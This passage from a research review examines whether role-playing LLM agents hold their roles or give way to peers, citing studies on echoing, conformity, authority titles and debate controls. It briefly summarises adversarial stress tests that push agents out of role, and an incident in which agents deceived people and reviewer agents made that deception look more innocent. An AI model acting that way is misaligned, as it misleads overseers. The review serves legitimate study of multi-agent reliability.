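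"Mirroring" may also be the wrong explanation for some cases. A customer agent that asks "Is there anything else I can assist you with?" may be copying the hotel or returning to its default Assistant persona. A return to the default would fit with customers echoing more often than sellers, since post-training teaches models to serve customers. The models in *Persistent Personas?* also moved towards their default. Similarly, the skeptical reviewer could become agreeable because its colleagues are, or because the model is agreeable by default. Replacing its colleagues with harsh ones should make it harsher if it is copying them, but should make little difference if it is returning to its default.

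### When does a role give way?

Conversations lasted 9.6 turns on average, and echoing began on average at turn 7.6. Much of it happened near the end, when the parties were closing the deal. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 rarely echoed, but when they did, it was around turns 3 and 4, so a conversation that ends before turn 7.6 can't be assumed safe.

In a second study, *Adversarial Stress Testing of Role-Playing Language Agents using Multi-Agent Evaluation*, Shouqi, Nazly and colleagues (2026) report a similar point of failure. They had one agent attack another that played a healthcare assistant, a customer support agent or a financial adviser, in conversations of ten turns. The agents typically abandoned their roles after turn 5, most often when the attacker challenged their authority or tried to confuse them. The attacker favoured easier strategies in the first three turns and had all of them available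 only later, so the agents may have failed late partly because the strongest attacks came late.

The comparison condition suggests that the kind of pressure matters more than the number of turns. When the attacker used only direct attempts to override the role, the healthcare assistant's role fidelity was 0.742 out of 1. With a mixture of strategies it was 0.531, over the same ten turns. Shouqi and colleagues also calculated a drift index,

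*DI* = max(0, *μ*(early) − *μ*(late)),

where *μ* is the density of words typical of the role in each half of the conversation. It rose from 0.118 to 0.312. Because the index can't go below zero, random changes in vocabulary push its average up even if the role is stable. The fidelity score also relies on keywords. It counts "to be honest" as a sign of abandoning the role and "you have" as a sign of making a diagnosis. The scores for fidelity correlated well with human ratings (0.82), but the human raters did not check the drift index.

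### What comes first, and who wrote it

Agents that work one after another often share a written record, and its early entries can affect every agent that reads it later. In *Ask WhAI*, Moore, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulated a child with sudden, severe obsessive-compulsive symptoms after an infection. Doctors disagree about whether infections cause such cases. Agents playing a pediatrician, a neurologist, a psychiatrist and a rheumatologist saw the child in 16 encounters and wrote to a shared medical record. Moore and colleagues ran the simulation with the specialists in six different orders, three times each, and measured how strongly the pediatrician believed that an infection was the cause.

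The pediatrician's belief depended on the order in which the specialists came. Rheumatologists influenced it most when they came early, and neurologists influenced it least. Early notes continued to shape later reasoning even when new evidence contradicted them, and hiding those notes reduced the effect. But changing the order also changed the evidence, because test results appeared only after a specialist had requested the test. Some of the order effect may therefore be a reasonable response to different facts. The study also used only one invented case.

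Some roles lasted better than others. A bulletin from a medical academy, added to what all the agents read, moved the pediatrician from skeptical at the first encounter to believing at the fifteenth, but it did not change the neurologist's stance. The pediatrician's skepticism also depended on the question. When Moore and colleagues asked for its stance on an infectious cause at the second encounter, it was skeptical, but when they asked for a list of likely diagnoses instead, it put the disputed syndrome first. Similarly, how skeptical the skeptical reviewer seems may depend on whether a builder asks it "Are you convinced?" or asks it to list the paper's errors.

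### Remembering who was right

A note about the author's record is a special case, because a record of accuracy is legitimate evidence. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, tested the effect of such a record with BenchForm, a set of 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. A model answered after six scripted peers, which all gave the same answer, and it was never told which answers were correct. In the Trust condition, the peers answered earlier questions correctly and then got the current one wrong. The Doubt condition reversed this.

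The table shows the percentage of questions that the largest model of each family answered correctly alone but wrongly with peers. "No record" means that the peers gave a wrong answer and there were no earlier rounds.

| Model | No record, peers wrong | Peers right before, wrong now | Peers wrong before, right now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-27B | 39.7 | 28.4 | 66.1 |
| Llama3-70B | 14.7 | 44.4 | 69.9 |
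| Qwen2-72B | 28.9 | 30.5 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 24.4 | 37.9 | 26.6 |
| Llama3.1-405B | 10.0 | 15.3 | 43.2 |

When its peers had a good record, Llama3-70B became three times as likely to follow them into an error, while Qwen2-72B hardly changed and Gemma2-27B became less likely to follow. In the Doubt condition, several models rejected their peers' correct answer, even though they would have given it alone. Weng and colleagues call this conformity too, but "distrust" describes it better because the models moved away from their peers.

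One earlier round produced much of the effect on Llama3-70B. Its error rate in the Trust condition was 33.9% after one round and 44.4% after five. A single note about the author might therefore matter nearly as much as a long file. The extra rounds also lengthened the prompt, which may explain some of the increase. Testing a record in which the peers were right half the time would show how much their accuracy contributed. These models are now several generations old.

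### Evidence that personas last

Not every study finds that roles fade. In *The Social Laboratory*, Reza (2025) had two Llama-3.2-3B agents debate 362 topics, one as an "evidence-driven analyst" and the other as a "values-focused ethicist". The analyst reported more cognitive effort than the ethicist in both three-round and seven-round debates. Reza concludes that personas induce stable psychological profiles.

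The agents reported these profiles themselves, and a model that reads "evidence-driven analyst" in its prompt can report high effort without reasoning any differently. The agents also differed in more than persona, since the analyst's stated incentive was truth and the ethicist's was persuasion. Their final positions were very similar, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892 after seven. That similarity partly reflects the shared topic, because two opposed statements about rent control also resemble each other. Still, an agent can apparently keep describing itself as its role suggests while its position moves towards its partner's.

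Two "contrarian" agents on a different model, gpt-oss-20B, agreed much less after five rounds, and many of their debates ended with similarities between 0.3 and 0.7. This is better evidence that a role can last, although the change of model may explain some of the difference.

A group can also drift away from its task while its members keep their personas. Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025) call this "problem drift" in *Stay Focused* and measure it by whether the group's answer gets worse over seven turns. A test of role fidelity could miss it because it concerns the task.

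### Can reminders and declarations repair drift?

Shekkizhar and colleagues tried to keep agents in their roles by restating the role every few turns, but this failed. Their software added the role text to the agent's own last message in its history. Agents began to write such reminders themselves and send them to their partners, and one customer agent still told the hotel agent that it had saved the hotel's booking details. The reminders may have failed because they appeared in the agent's own messages, so the model treated them as examples of how it writes. Putting them in separate messages from the software might work better.

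Requiring agents to declare their role worked better. Each reply had one field for the role and another for the message, and the partner received only the message. Echoing fell to about 9% in the GPT and Claude Sonnet models. That figure is not comparable with the 70% maximum, because the test left out the Gemini models, which included the worst performer. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 were already at or below 13% without the declaration.

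*Detecting and Repairing Role Drift in Multi-Agent Collaboration with Lightweight Protocols* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, presents a system called RoleFix. A planner, a coder, a reviewer and a tester, all running on GPT-4, worked on 150 software and research tasks. On each turn, they had to declare their role, what they would deliver and what they needed from others. A detector looked for departures from these roles, such as a reviewer rewriting code. If it found one, the system asked the agent to reflect, and after repeated failures it gave the work to another agent.

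| Version | Drifting turns per task | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No protocol | 18.7 | 52.3 |
| Declarations only | 12.4 | 61.8 |
| Declarations and detection | 8.9 | 68.5 |
| Full RoleFix | 6.1 | 76.1 |

The declarations reduced drift by a third, but they included commitments and dependencies, so the role's name may have contributed little. Wang and colleagues also count unproductive debates and duplicated work as role drift, and better coordination alone could reduce both. They do not say whether people or the detector counted the drifting turns in this experiment. If the detector did, agents could lower the count partly by using the vocabulary it looks for. The rise in completed tasks is harder to explain by vocabulary.

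Asking an agent to recheck its answer can reduce or increase its errors. In Weng and colleagues' Trust condition, it lowered Llama3-70B's error rate from 44.4% to 22.8% but raised Qwen2-72B's from 30.5% to 45.0%, because Qwen tended to switch to the majority's answer.

None of these repairs would correct the note that the author has always been right. The reviewer would still read it, even after declaring itself skeptical on every turn. The builder would do better to store which figures the reviewer checked, when, and against which table, and to withhold the author's track record until the reviewer has opened the current table. When a note turns out to be wrong, deleting it is safer than adding a correction underneath.

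## When does a skeptical agent give way to confident peers?

The skeptical reviewer in the editorial office reads two colleagues' praise before it decides on the summary. Even if it remembers its role and has accurate records, it may accept the wrong figure because its colleagues did, which would be conformity. If their reasons changed its answer, that would be persuasion. Most experiments record only that an agent switched to its peers' answer, and "giving way" here means only that switch.

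These experiments are modelled on one by the psychologist Solomon Asch, who in 1951 asked people to match the lengths of lines after actors posing as participants had all given the same wrong answer. His participants followed the actors on about 32% of these trials. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) cites this figure when it sets a similar baseline for language models facing seven unanimous peers. People conformed less when the group was not unanimous. Other psychologists later distinguished between conforming because other people's answers serve as evidence and conforming to gain the group's acceptance.

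The reviewer's colleagues could put pressure on it through their number, their agreement with one another, their confident tone, a title such as "senior editor", or well-written arguments. In an ordinary debate between agents, these pressures occur together, and researchers have separated only some of them.

### How many peers, and do they all agree?

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) conclude in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* that peers mislead models much more easily than they correct them. In their experiment, four small open models answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions, then answered again after seeing the answers of six simulated peers, without reasons. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers. When all six were right, the models corrected 51.5% of their wrong ones. These rates were 47.3 and 18.8 percentage points higher, respectively,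 than when the peers disagreed with each other.

Much of that difference depends on the comparison condition, in which three peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The correct answer therefore already led the vote, which helps an agent keep a correct answer or fix a wrong one. This comparison makes unanimous wrong peers look more harmful, and unanimous correct peers less helpful, than a neutral baseline would.

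A later study by two of the same researchers, *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026), has a more neutral baseline. It asked six small open models each question twice. When the models were only asked to double-check in between, they changed 10.3% of their correct answers to wrong ones and corrected 7.6% of their wrong answers. When they instead saw six unanimous lines such as "Alice: I'm fairly sure it's B", the rates were 66.8% and 63.4%. The peers' lines thus raised the two rates by nearly the same amount, 56.5 and 55.8 points. The two studies used different sets of models, and when the peers in the later study were wrong, they always endorsed the wrong answer that the model itself found most plausible, which should have made misleading it easier. It seems safer to conclude that these models follow unanimous peers whether the peers are right or wrong.

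Results also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5% of its correct answers when all the peers were wrong, while Gemma-2-9B abandoned 18.4%. This doesn't make Gemma the better skeptic, because it rarely changed its answers even when all the peers were right, correcting only 5.0% of its wrong ones.

Neither study isolates the effect of unanimity, because the unanimous groups also had more peers giving the wrong answer than the split groups did. A cleaner test would keep five peers wrong and have the sixth either agree with them or dissent.

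In a separate test on two models, Hu and Qu varied the number of named speakers who gave the wrong answer. With one such speaker, the models abandoned 51.3% of their correct answers, and with six they abandoned 62.7%. The area chairs in Xie and colleagues' experiment were much more sensitive to the size of the majority, but they also had a detailed dissenting review to weigh against the majority view.

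### Confidence and polish

Confidence has been studied less carefully. Qu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models followed peers more often when those peers appeared confident. Hu and Qu say that a 2025 study by Zhong and colleagues separated confidence from majority size and peer expertise. The newer experiments on peers do not vary confidence on its own.

Qu and colleagues' closest test of peer confidence varied how many of the six peers committed to an answer, while the rest wrote that they were unsure. Models changed 25.3% of their answers when no peers committed and 34.9% when all of them did. But the unsure peers named no answer, so the test shows the effect of more peers taking a side, not whether "I am certain it's B" has more effect than "I think it's B". In a comparison by Hu and Qu, the hedged "Alice: I'm fairly sure it's B" changed more correct answers (66.8%) than the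 flat "Person 1: The answer is B" (57.4%), although only the hedged line gave the speaker a name.

*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) had one agent decide after hearing from peers that argued for wrong answers. The deciding agent's accuracy fell further when the peers were more capable models, such as GPT-4o rather than GPT-4o mini. A more capable model probably writes more polished prose, but it also finds better arguments and more plausible errors. To isolate the effect of polish, researchers would have to give the agent the same argument in a plain and a polished version.

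An agent may also give way more readily to peers whose phrasing resembles its own. In several tasks, a deciding agent on Qwen2.5-7B lost more accuracy when its peers ran on Qwen2.5-14B than when they ran on GPT-4o. If familiar phrasing explains this, the reviewer in the editorial office could be easier for its colleagues to sway, because they run on the same model as it does.

### Does a title persuade others or make its holder firmer?

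A peer's title adds little when the peers already agree. In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, models facing six peers who all gave the same wrong answer abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers, and 65.0% when one of those peers had a title such as "team leader". They also report that models followed titled peers 28 to 30 points more often when there were five of them than when there was one. In that test, however, all the titled peers backed one answer and all the others backed another, so each added title also meant one more peer backing the titled peers' answer. The increase could come entirely from the number of peers backing that answer.

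*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) varied the strength of the authority behind a stated norm, from a casual remark by a few people to an order from the executives. Across eight models, agents conformed in 80% to 88% of cases, and stronger authority did not consistently increase conformity. Rates that high left little room for an increase.

*Belief in Authority* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) studied titles in longer conversations. Two agents discussed which of two texts was better, a question that seldom has a correct answer. One agent was named "General Public", and the other had one of nine titles, which conveyed formal position (such as judge), personal respect (such as mentor) or knowledge (such as expert). Their role prompts were otherwise the same, and both told the agent to think critically. Over twelve turns, Choi and colleagues compared General Public's preference with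 the one its titled partner held after replying once.

The General Public agent usually moved towards its partner's view, mostly within the first four turns. On a set of 80 text pairs, its agreement with the expert rose from 70.0% to 76.3% with GPT-4o and from 82.5% to 92.5% with DeepSeek R1. Roles based on formal position had the weakest effect. With GPT-4o as the judge, agreement fell from 86.3% to 85.0%.

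The titled agents also gave reasons, so persuasion could explain these movements. To test this, Choi and colleagues took finished conversations between two General Public agents and changed only the second speaker's name. On GPT-4o, the two speakers initially agreed in 91.3% of cases, but this fell to 65.0% when the second speaker was called an "expert" and 53.8% when it was called a "judge". The title evidently made its holder less likely to share the first speaker's view. Choi and colleagues conclude that titled agents gain influence by keeping their positions while the ordinary agent remains flexible.

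There is fairly good evidence that titles make their holders firmer on GPT-4o, but the evidence is weak for DeepSeek R1, whose initial agreement with the expert on the second set of texts was 86.7% with or without a title. There is less evidence that the ordinary agent yields to the title. On GPT-4o, General Public's agreement with the relabelled expert rose by only 5 points by turn 4. It rose by 7.5 points with an untitled partner, even though those two had disagreed far less at the start.

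GPT-4o's titled agents declared ties in 12% to 45% of the free conversations. General Public's agreement fell when its partner had declared a tie and rose when its partner had taken a side. Choi and colleagues infer that authority has an effect only when the agent holding it takes a clear position. But the same pattern would appear if General Public declared fewer ties as the conversation went on.

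This suggests that in the editorial office, the reviewer's own title may matter more than its colleagues' titles. Calling the agent "judge" rather than "assistant" might make it a firmer reviewer, but nobody has tested this on a task where firmness could be right or wrong.

### Agents that were told to resist

None of the agents so far in this section had a role that told it to resist its peers. The agents that faced simulated peers had no role at all, and those of Choi and colleagues had titles and a general request to think critically. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing a skeptical reviewer. It compares eight system prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker", which reasons independently and is willing to disagree, to a "peacemaker", which seeks harmony even at the expense of accuracy. It also includes runs without any of these prompts, which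 are close to an unlabelled control. Because each prompt spelled out the behaviour, the experiment cannot show what a label alone would do.

In a study by Yao and colleagues, two or three agents on Qwen3-32B or Llama 3.3-70B debated multiple-choice questions for five rounds. Among debates that began with at least one correct and one wrong answer, the study counted a "disagreement collapse" whenever the agents did not all end with the correct answer. On commonsense questions, without any persona, this happened in 86.4% of such debates between two Llama agents and 49.4% of those among three. Despite the name, the rate doesn't show how often a correct agent gave way, because a debate in which a correct agent and its partner both keep their original answers also counts as a collapse.

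A second, more relevant measure records how often an agent abandoned a correct answer during a disagreement. It correlated strongly (*r* = 0.902) with GPT-5-mini's scores for echoing others. Yao and colleagues take this to mean that agents went wrong through superficial agreement. But GPT-5-mini had instructions to look for changes that matched other agents' answers, so an agent that often changed its answer would tend to score high on both measures, whatever its reasons.

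The personas had modest effects. Across 45 combinations, two Qwen agents scored between 82.0% and 83.9% on the commonsense questions, and they did worst when both were peacemakers. When Qwen debated Llama, accuracy ranged from 79.0% to 82.1% across 81 combinations and was highest with two troublemakers. The largest gap between the best and worst combinations was 5.9 points, on a harder set of 1,000 questions. An accuracy of about 66% on that many questions has a standard error of 1.5 points, so the best and worst of several dozen combinations could differ by a few points by chance alone.

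Yao and colleagues recommend mixing peacemakers with troublemakers, but in their test of Qwen and Llama on the commonsense questions, two troublemakers did best. No combination in either pairing reached the 85.5% that Qwen scored on these questions without a debate. The evidence more consistently supports the narrower point that making every agent agreeable is a bad idea.

In another version, a judge read the debate and chose one of the debaters' answers. This role is closer to the reviewer's, and the judge's persona hardly changed the group's accuracy. That may be partly because a judge can affect the result only when the debaters disagree, and an agreeable judge then has no obvious side to please. The judges were also poor at telling which debater was right, and making them more skeptical does not help with that. When exactly one of two debaters was right, judges without a persona picked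 the wrong answer 36% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice.

### What changes when the peers are taken away?

Besides seeing its peers' answers, an agent in a debate gets a second chance to answer and a longer prompt, and either could change its answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) controlled for both in *The Cost of Consensus*. They ran teams of ten copies of one small model, with no roles, on hard mathematics and science questions. The copies answered, revised twice, and then voted. In the debate condition, each copy saw the answers and reasoning of its nine peers before revising. In one control, it received the same revision prompt and its own previous answer, but nothing from peers. In the other, it received reasoning about unrelated problems.

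The table gives the teams' final accuracy in each condition, followed by how individual agents fared in the debate. All figures are percentages.

| Task and model | Revises alone | Unrelated reasoning | Peers' reasoning | Correct answers abandoned in debate | Wrong answers corrected in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0 | 63.2 | 58.8 | 6.9 | 18.8 |
| Mathematics, Ministral-3-8B | 48.3 | 31.3 | 20.7 | 70.0 | 10.7 |
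| Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 41.0 | 40.3 | 39.3 | 10.9 | 8.0 |
| Science, Qwen2.5-7B | 66.7 | 65.0 | 60.7 | 12.9 | 18.9 |
| Science, Ministral-3-8B | 65.3 | 65.3 | 62.0 | 14.8 | 17.7 |
| Science, Llama-3.1-8B | 47.7 | 43.7 | 45.0 | 21.4 | 15.8 |

Teams that debated never beat teams whose members revised alone, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. On mathematics, Qwen teams that debated scored higher than a single agent answering once (25.6%). Nearly all of that gain came from the chance to revise, though without the controls it would have looked like a benefit of debate.

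Ministral agents abandoned 70% of their correct answers on the mathematics problems, the most striking figure in the table, but probably not because they were conforming. They adopted their peers' most common answer only 26.5% of the time, and they agreed with one another less after a debate (42.3%) than after revising alone (55.2%). Their peers' reasoning seems to have confused them. Unrelated reasoning accounts for 17 points of the loss in accuracy compared with revising alone, and relevant reasoning for a further 10.6.

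Qwen seems more conformist. On the science questions, debate raised agreement among its agents to 90.1%, from 81.7% when they revised alone. This increase of about 8 points is a better guide to the influence of peers than how often the agents adopted the most common answer (85.5%), because many of them would have given that answer anyway.

Qwen agents usually adopted the most common answer even when they saw only two peers instead of nine. They did so 69.4% of the time on mathematics with two peers, compared with 73.4% with nine, and 77.2% of the time on science, compared with 85.5%. Agents also tended to favour the peer with the highest stated confidence. The software always listed that peer first, so either its confidence or its position could explain the preference.

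### Why do agents give way?

Training for agreeableness is the most common explanation. Human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, and models trained on those ratings may learn to agree with anyone. Yao and colleagues and Bertalanič and Fortuna both mention this, but neither study compares a model before and after such training. Hu and Qu's experiment gives some reason to doubt that a tendency to please peers is the main cause. When they removed the speakers and left only the repeated line "The answer is B", the models still abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers, about as many as with named peers.

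The models might read a line without a speaker as the user's own claim and defer to it, which would still be agreeableness. That explanation fits less well with another result. When the same wrong answer appeared in what the prompt presented as a corrupted log, the models abandoned 67.7% of their correct answers, although agreeableness gives no reason to defer to a log.

A second explanation is uncertainty, since an agent that is unsure of its answer has more reason to consult others, but the effect is modest. The speakerless line changed 77.3% of correct answers when the model's initial probability was below 0.9, compared with 66.5% overall. It also changed 52% to 70% of answers with an initial probability above 0.99. Hu and Qu found that initial confidence was a poor predictor of which answers would change. The new wrong answers had an average probability of 0.92, so an agent's confidence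 after a debate does not show that it considered the question carefully.

Agents may also treat peer messages as evidence, which can be perfectly reasonable. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the reviewer is 90% sure of one, and six colleagues who are each right 70% of the time choose the other. If the colleagues judged independently, the odds in favour of their answer are

(0.7/0.3)⁶ × (0.1/0.9) ≈ 18 to 1,

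and the reviewer should give way. If all six copied one colleague, the factor 0.7/0.3 counts only once, and the odds are almost 4 to 1 in the reviewer's favour. Agents on the same model with the same documents are often closer to the second case. A label such as "skeptical" doesn't tell the reviewer which case it is in.

Hu and Qu tested the evidence explanation by changing a few words about where the line came from. With two models, a wrong answer attributed to "an expert" or "a retrieved reference" changed about 99% of correct answers, "a person" changed 91.5%, and "an unrelated random string" changed 52.0%. The models therefore took some account of whether the source could know anything, but did so badly, since a random string should change nothing. They also handled repetition poorly, as a single line with no speaker changed more answers (91.6%) than six named speakers who agreed (62.7%).

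The remaining explanation is that agents read peer messages as instructions. In Yao and colleagues' debates, the prompt told agents to use the other agents' solutions "as additional advice", so an agent that adopted a peer's answer was partly following its prompt. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, agents responded about the same whether a norm came from a casual remark or from the executives. This also fits the explanation, because an agent weighing evidence should treat those sources differently. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents in the Hugging Face incident may have taken requests on the message board for instructions. No experiment here tests this explanation against the others. A test could show an agent the same peer answers under the headings "advice to follow" and "unverified claims to check".

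### Reviewers that adopted the view of the agents they reviewed

The GPT-5.6 Sol agents that reviewed the incident's transcripts for Wijk and colleagues often adopted the view of the agent under review. The investigators feared that the summaries made the reviewed agents' deception look more innocent, or their coordination more impressive, than it was.

These reviewers faced no majority or vote, and the agents under review could not reply to them. A long account from one side was apparently enough to sway them. This resembles the effect of the speakerless lines in Hu and Qu, but with a far stronger model and real work. It is an informal observation without a count or a control. GPT-5.6 Sol produced some of the transcripts it reviewed, so similarity between the reviewer and the reviewed agent may have contributed, though most transcripts came from OpenAI's internal research model.

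Changing the prompts improved the results somewhat, but the investigators still thought a competent human with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They don't describe giving the reviewers a skeptical role, so the incident doesn't show whether such a label would have helped.

### Why more skepticism is not always better

Telling agents to resist their peers can protect correct answers, but it can also keep agents from correcting wrong ones. Qu and colleagues tried a mild version, in which the model reconsidered its answer once more after hearing from its peers. When the peers were unanimously wrong, the share of correct answers abandoned fell from 63.9% to 41.2%. When they were unanimously correct, the share of wrong answers corrected also fell, from 52.7% to 33.4%. The models tended to return to their first answer, whether or not it was right. In the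 terms used earlier for reviewers, this changed the models' criterion, with no sign that it improved their judgment.

Two experiments that Anthropic published in August 2026 show the harm this can do. In one, a listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using only the reports of four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the listener could catch the liar by noticing that it contradicted the others, but nobody told the listener that a source might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the Sonnet models' route decisions fell to 0.62, while that of Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85.

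In the other experiment, four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two investments, and then voted. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, but individual agents held private facts that should have settled the choice in favour of the better one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option in about 85% of 400 episodes. Groups on the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, which is worse than chance, because the shared facts misled them. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly.

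The lying scout in the first experiment and the agent with the decisive fact in the second look alike to the other agents because each contradicts what everyone else reports, though only the second is right. An agent that was more suspicious of every source would lose less to the liar, but it would also dismiss the colleague with the decisive fact. Less suspicion would have the opposite effect. Anthropic concludes that no single level of skepticism can fix both problems.

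Skepticism can also help in the second experiment. The agent with the private fact has to doubt the apparent consensus enough to press its point, while the others have to trust that agent enough to change their votes. The group's accuracy doesn't show which of these failed. Mythos 5 did best in both experiments, so a model can evidently improve at both. Anthropic mentions no skeptical role in either experiment. Giving one member of the group such a role would be a useful test, and the effect might depend on whether that member held the private fact.

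Anthropic points out that people handle the problem partly through institutions. Reputation discourages lying, for example, and courts discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness. A simple equivalent for the editorial office would be a harness that requires anyone who endorses or disputes a figure to attach the table row it came from. The reviewer could then check 2.5 against 2.25 without deciding which colleague to believe.

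## When an agent changes its answer, has it been persuaded?

Suppose the skeptical reviewer rejects the summary because it claims a speed-up of 2.5 and the table gives 2.25. A colleague replies that the table comes from an old run and that the appendix has a corrected one. The reviewer opens the appendix, finds 2.5 and accepts the summary. It has done its job, since a good skeptic should yield to a good argument. An experiment that counts every changed verdict as a failure would score this reviewer the same as one that accepted the summary because the other agents had.

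The reviewer could have changed its verdict for at least four reasons. It may have been persuaded, it may have conformed, or it may have found the appendix by itself on a second look. The change may also be chance, because a model given identical text can accept a summary in one run and reject it in the next.

Each explanation needs its own control. Repeating the same prompt measures how often the answer changes by chance. Giving the reviewer its earlier verdict and asking it to reconsider, without any input from its colleagues, shows what it would have changed alone. Adding the colleagues' verdicts without their reasons then shows the effect of their agreement, and adding the reasons shows what those contribute. A last control replaces the reasons with text of the same length that makes no relevant argument, like the unrelated reasoning in Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment.

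### How many agents change their answer without any peers?

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used most of these controls. Five copies of GPT-4o, by now an old model, answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Although the copies had the same prompt and ran at temperature 0, a setting that should make a model's output repeatable, they disagreed by chance on 1,048 questions.

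Hao and colleagues had all five agents answer 1,040 of these questions again, which gives 5,200 pairs of an agent and a question. Each agent did so under three separate conditions, always starting from its own first answer, *a*₀. In the first condition it reconsidered alone and gave the answer *a*₁. In the second it also saw the other four agents' answers and gave *a*₂. In the third it saw their reasoning as well and gave *a*₃. The classification applies these rules in order:

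- **Reconsideration instability:** *a*₁ ≠ *a*₀.
- **Strict conformity:** *a*₁ = *a*₀, but *a*₂ ≠ *a*₀ and *a*₂ is an answer that a peer gave.
- **Reasoning-only adoption:** *a*₁ = *a*₂ = *a*₀, but *a*₃ ≠ *a*₀ and *a*₃ is an answer that a peer gave.

| What the agent did | Pairs | Share of all pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer when reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 37.0 |
| Adopted a peer's answer after seeing only the answers | 960 | 18.5 |
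| Adopted a peer's answer only after reading the reasoning | 487 | 9.4 |
| Changed in some other way | 143 | 2.8 |
| Never changed | 1,687 | 32.4 |

The strict-conformity rate divides the second row by the number of pairs that stayed the same when the agent reconsidered alone:

960 / (5,200 − 1,923) = 29.3%.

In the second condition, agents changed 46.9% of their answers after looking at their peers' answers. Someone who had only this result might have attributed all of these changes to conformity.

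### An example with invented numbers

The skeptical reviewer has rejected 200 summaries that its colleagues approve. When it sees their verdicts, it accepts 80 of them, a raw switch rate of 40%. When it reconsiders the same 200 alone in a separate run, it accepts 50. Thirty summaries are in both groups, so the reviewer accepts the other 50 of the 80 only when it sees its colleagues' verdicts. Under the strict definition, the rate is 50 of the 150 summaries it still rejects when alone, or 33%. Those 50 are 25% of all 200 summaries.

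Even 25% is probably too high. The reviewer also changed its answer on 20 summaries only when it was alone, so colleagues couldn't have influenced those changes. If chance produces about as many one-off changes in the run with colleagues, it accounts for 20 of the 50 that occurred only in that run. That leaves 30 summaries, or 15% of the total, compared with a raw rate of 40%.

The same subtraction can be applied to the real data. Agents changed 2,436 answers when they could see their peers' answers, and they also changed 1,342 of these when reconsidering alone. So they changed 1,094 only when they saw peers' answers and 581 only when they reconsidered alone. The difference is 513 pairs, or 9.9% of the total, about half of what the strict definition assigns to conformity. The 9.9% may be too low, because peers who share an agent's answer can also keep the agent from changing it. Having agents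 reconsider alone twice would show how much of the 18.5% is due to chance.

The wording of the control also affects how often a model changes its answers. In a side experiment on another benchmark, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. Models differ even more. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers when reconsidering alone, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed fewer, 47.8%, when it saw its peers' answers.

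### Did the reasons do the persuading?

The 487 adoptions that happened only after the agent read its peers' reasoning are the best candidates for persuasion, but they did not improve the answers overall. In 146 of them a wrong answer became right, in 166 a right answer became wrong, and in 175 one wrong answer replaced another. The 960 cases of strict conformity had slightly better results, with 349 corrections and 295 new errors. Of the wrong agents that were stable alone, 49% had no peer with the right answer, so adopting a peer's answer could not have corrected them.

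Hao and colleagues found that agents were more likely to switch from a wrong answer to a right one than the reverse. After adjusting for how many peers supported the agent's own answer, wrong agents adopted a right answer in 33.1% of cases and right agents adopted a wrong one in 24.4%. The agents did not blindly follow their peers' agreement, even though they saw no reasoning.

To test what in a message changes an agent's answer, Hao and colleagues showed one agent a single peer's wrong answer and varied the text that came with it. GPT-4o adopted the bare answer in 64.4% of cases, rising to 78.2% when the peer added empty phrases about how well the option suited the question and 87.0% when the peer gave a specific but mistaken argument. More than half of the increase therefore came with text containing no argument. DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopted the bare answer in 20.0% of cases, the answer with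 empty phrases in only 11.8%, and the answer with a specific argument in 37.2%, a pattern that looks much more like persuasion. The researchers picked questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, and the texts differed in length, so these rates are not typical of ordinary debates.

An agent's own explanation is a poor guide to why it changed its answer. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, made agents answer immediately after reading their peers' messages, before they could write any reasoning. With Qwen3.5-9B, this early answer already matched the agent's eventual new answer in 65.4% of the changes made during debate, compared with 22.3% when agents reconsidered alone. Two other small models showed the same pattern less strongly. Much of the written reasoning therefore came after the model could already give its new answer. This doesn't rule out persuasion,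 because the agent had already read its peers' arguments and they may have persuaded it immediately. But if the skeptical reviewer accepts a summary and lists three reasons, the list is weak evidence that those reasons caused the acceptance.

Hao and colleagues told agents to change their answer only if they could identify a concrete fault in it, which is close to what "skeptical" should mean. They used this instruction for the 20% of pairs most likely to adopt a peer's answer. Harmful adoptions fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy. The instruction did help a group of agents chosen because their initial answers were right, but a builder rarely knows which agents those are.

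### Public agreement and private answers

An agent can also change its public statement without changing its private answer, as with the agents that Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues asked to comment off the record. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *Believed but Not Said*. They ran discussions of factual questions among ten agents, up to three of which kept asserting the same false answer. After every round, they asked each of the other agents for its answer in a separate call, and no other agent saw the reply. When three agents asserted the false answer, the others gave it privately in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%.

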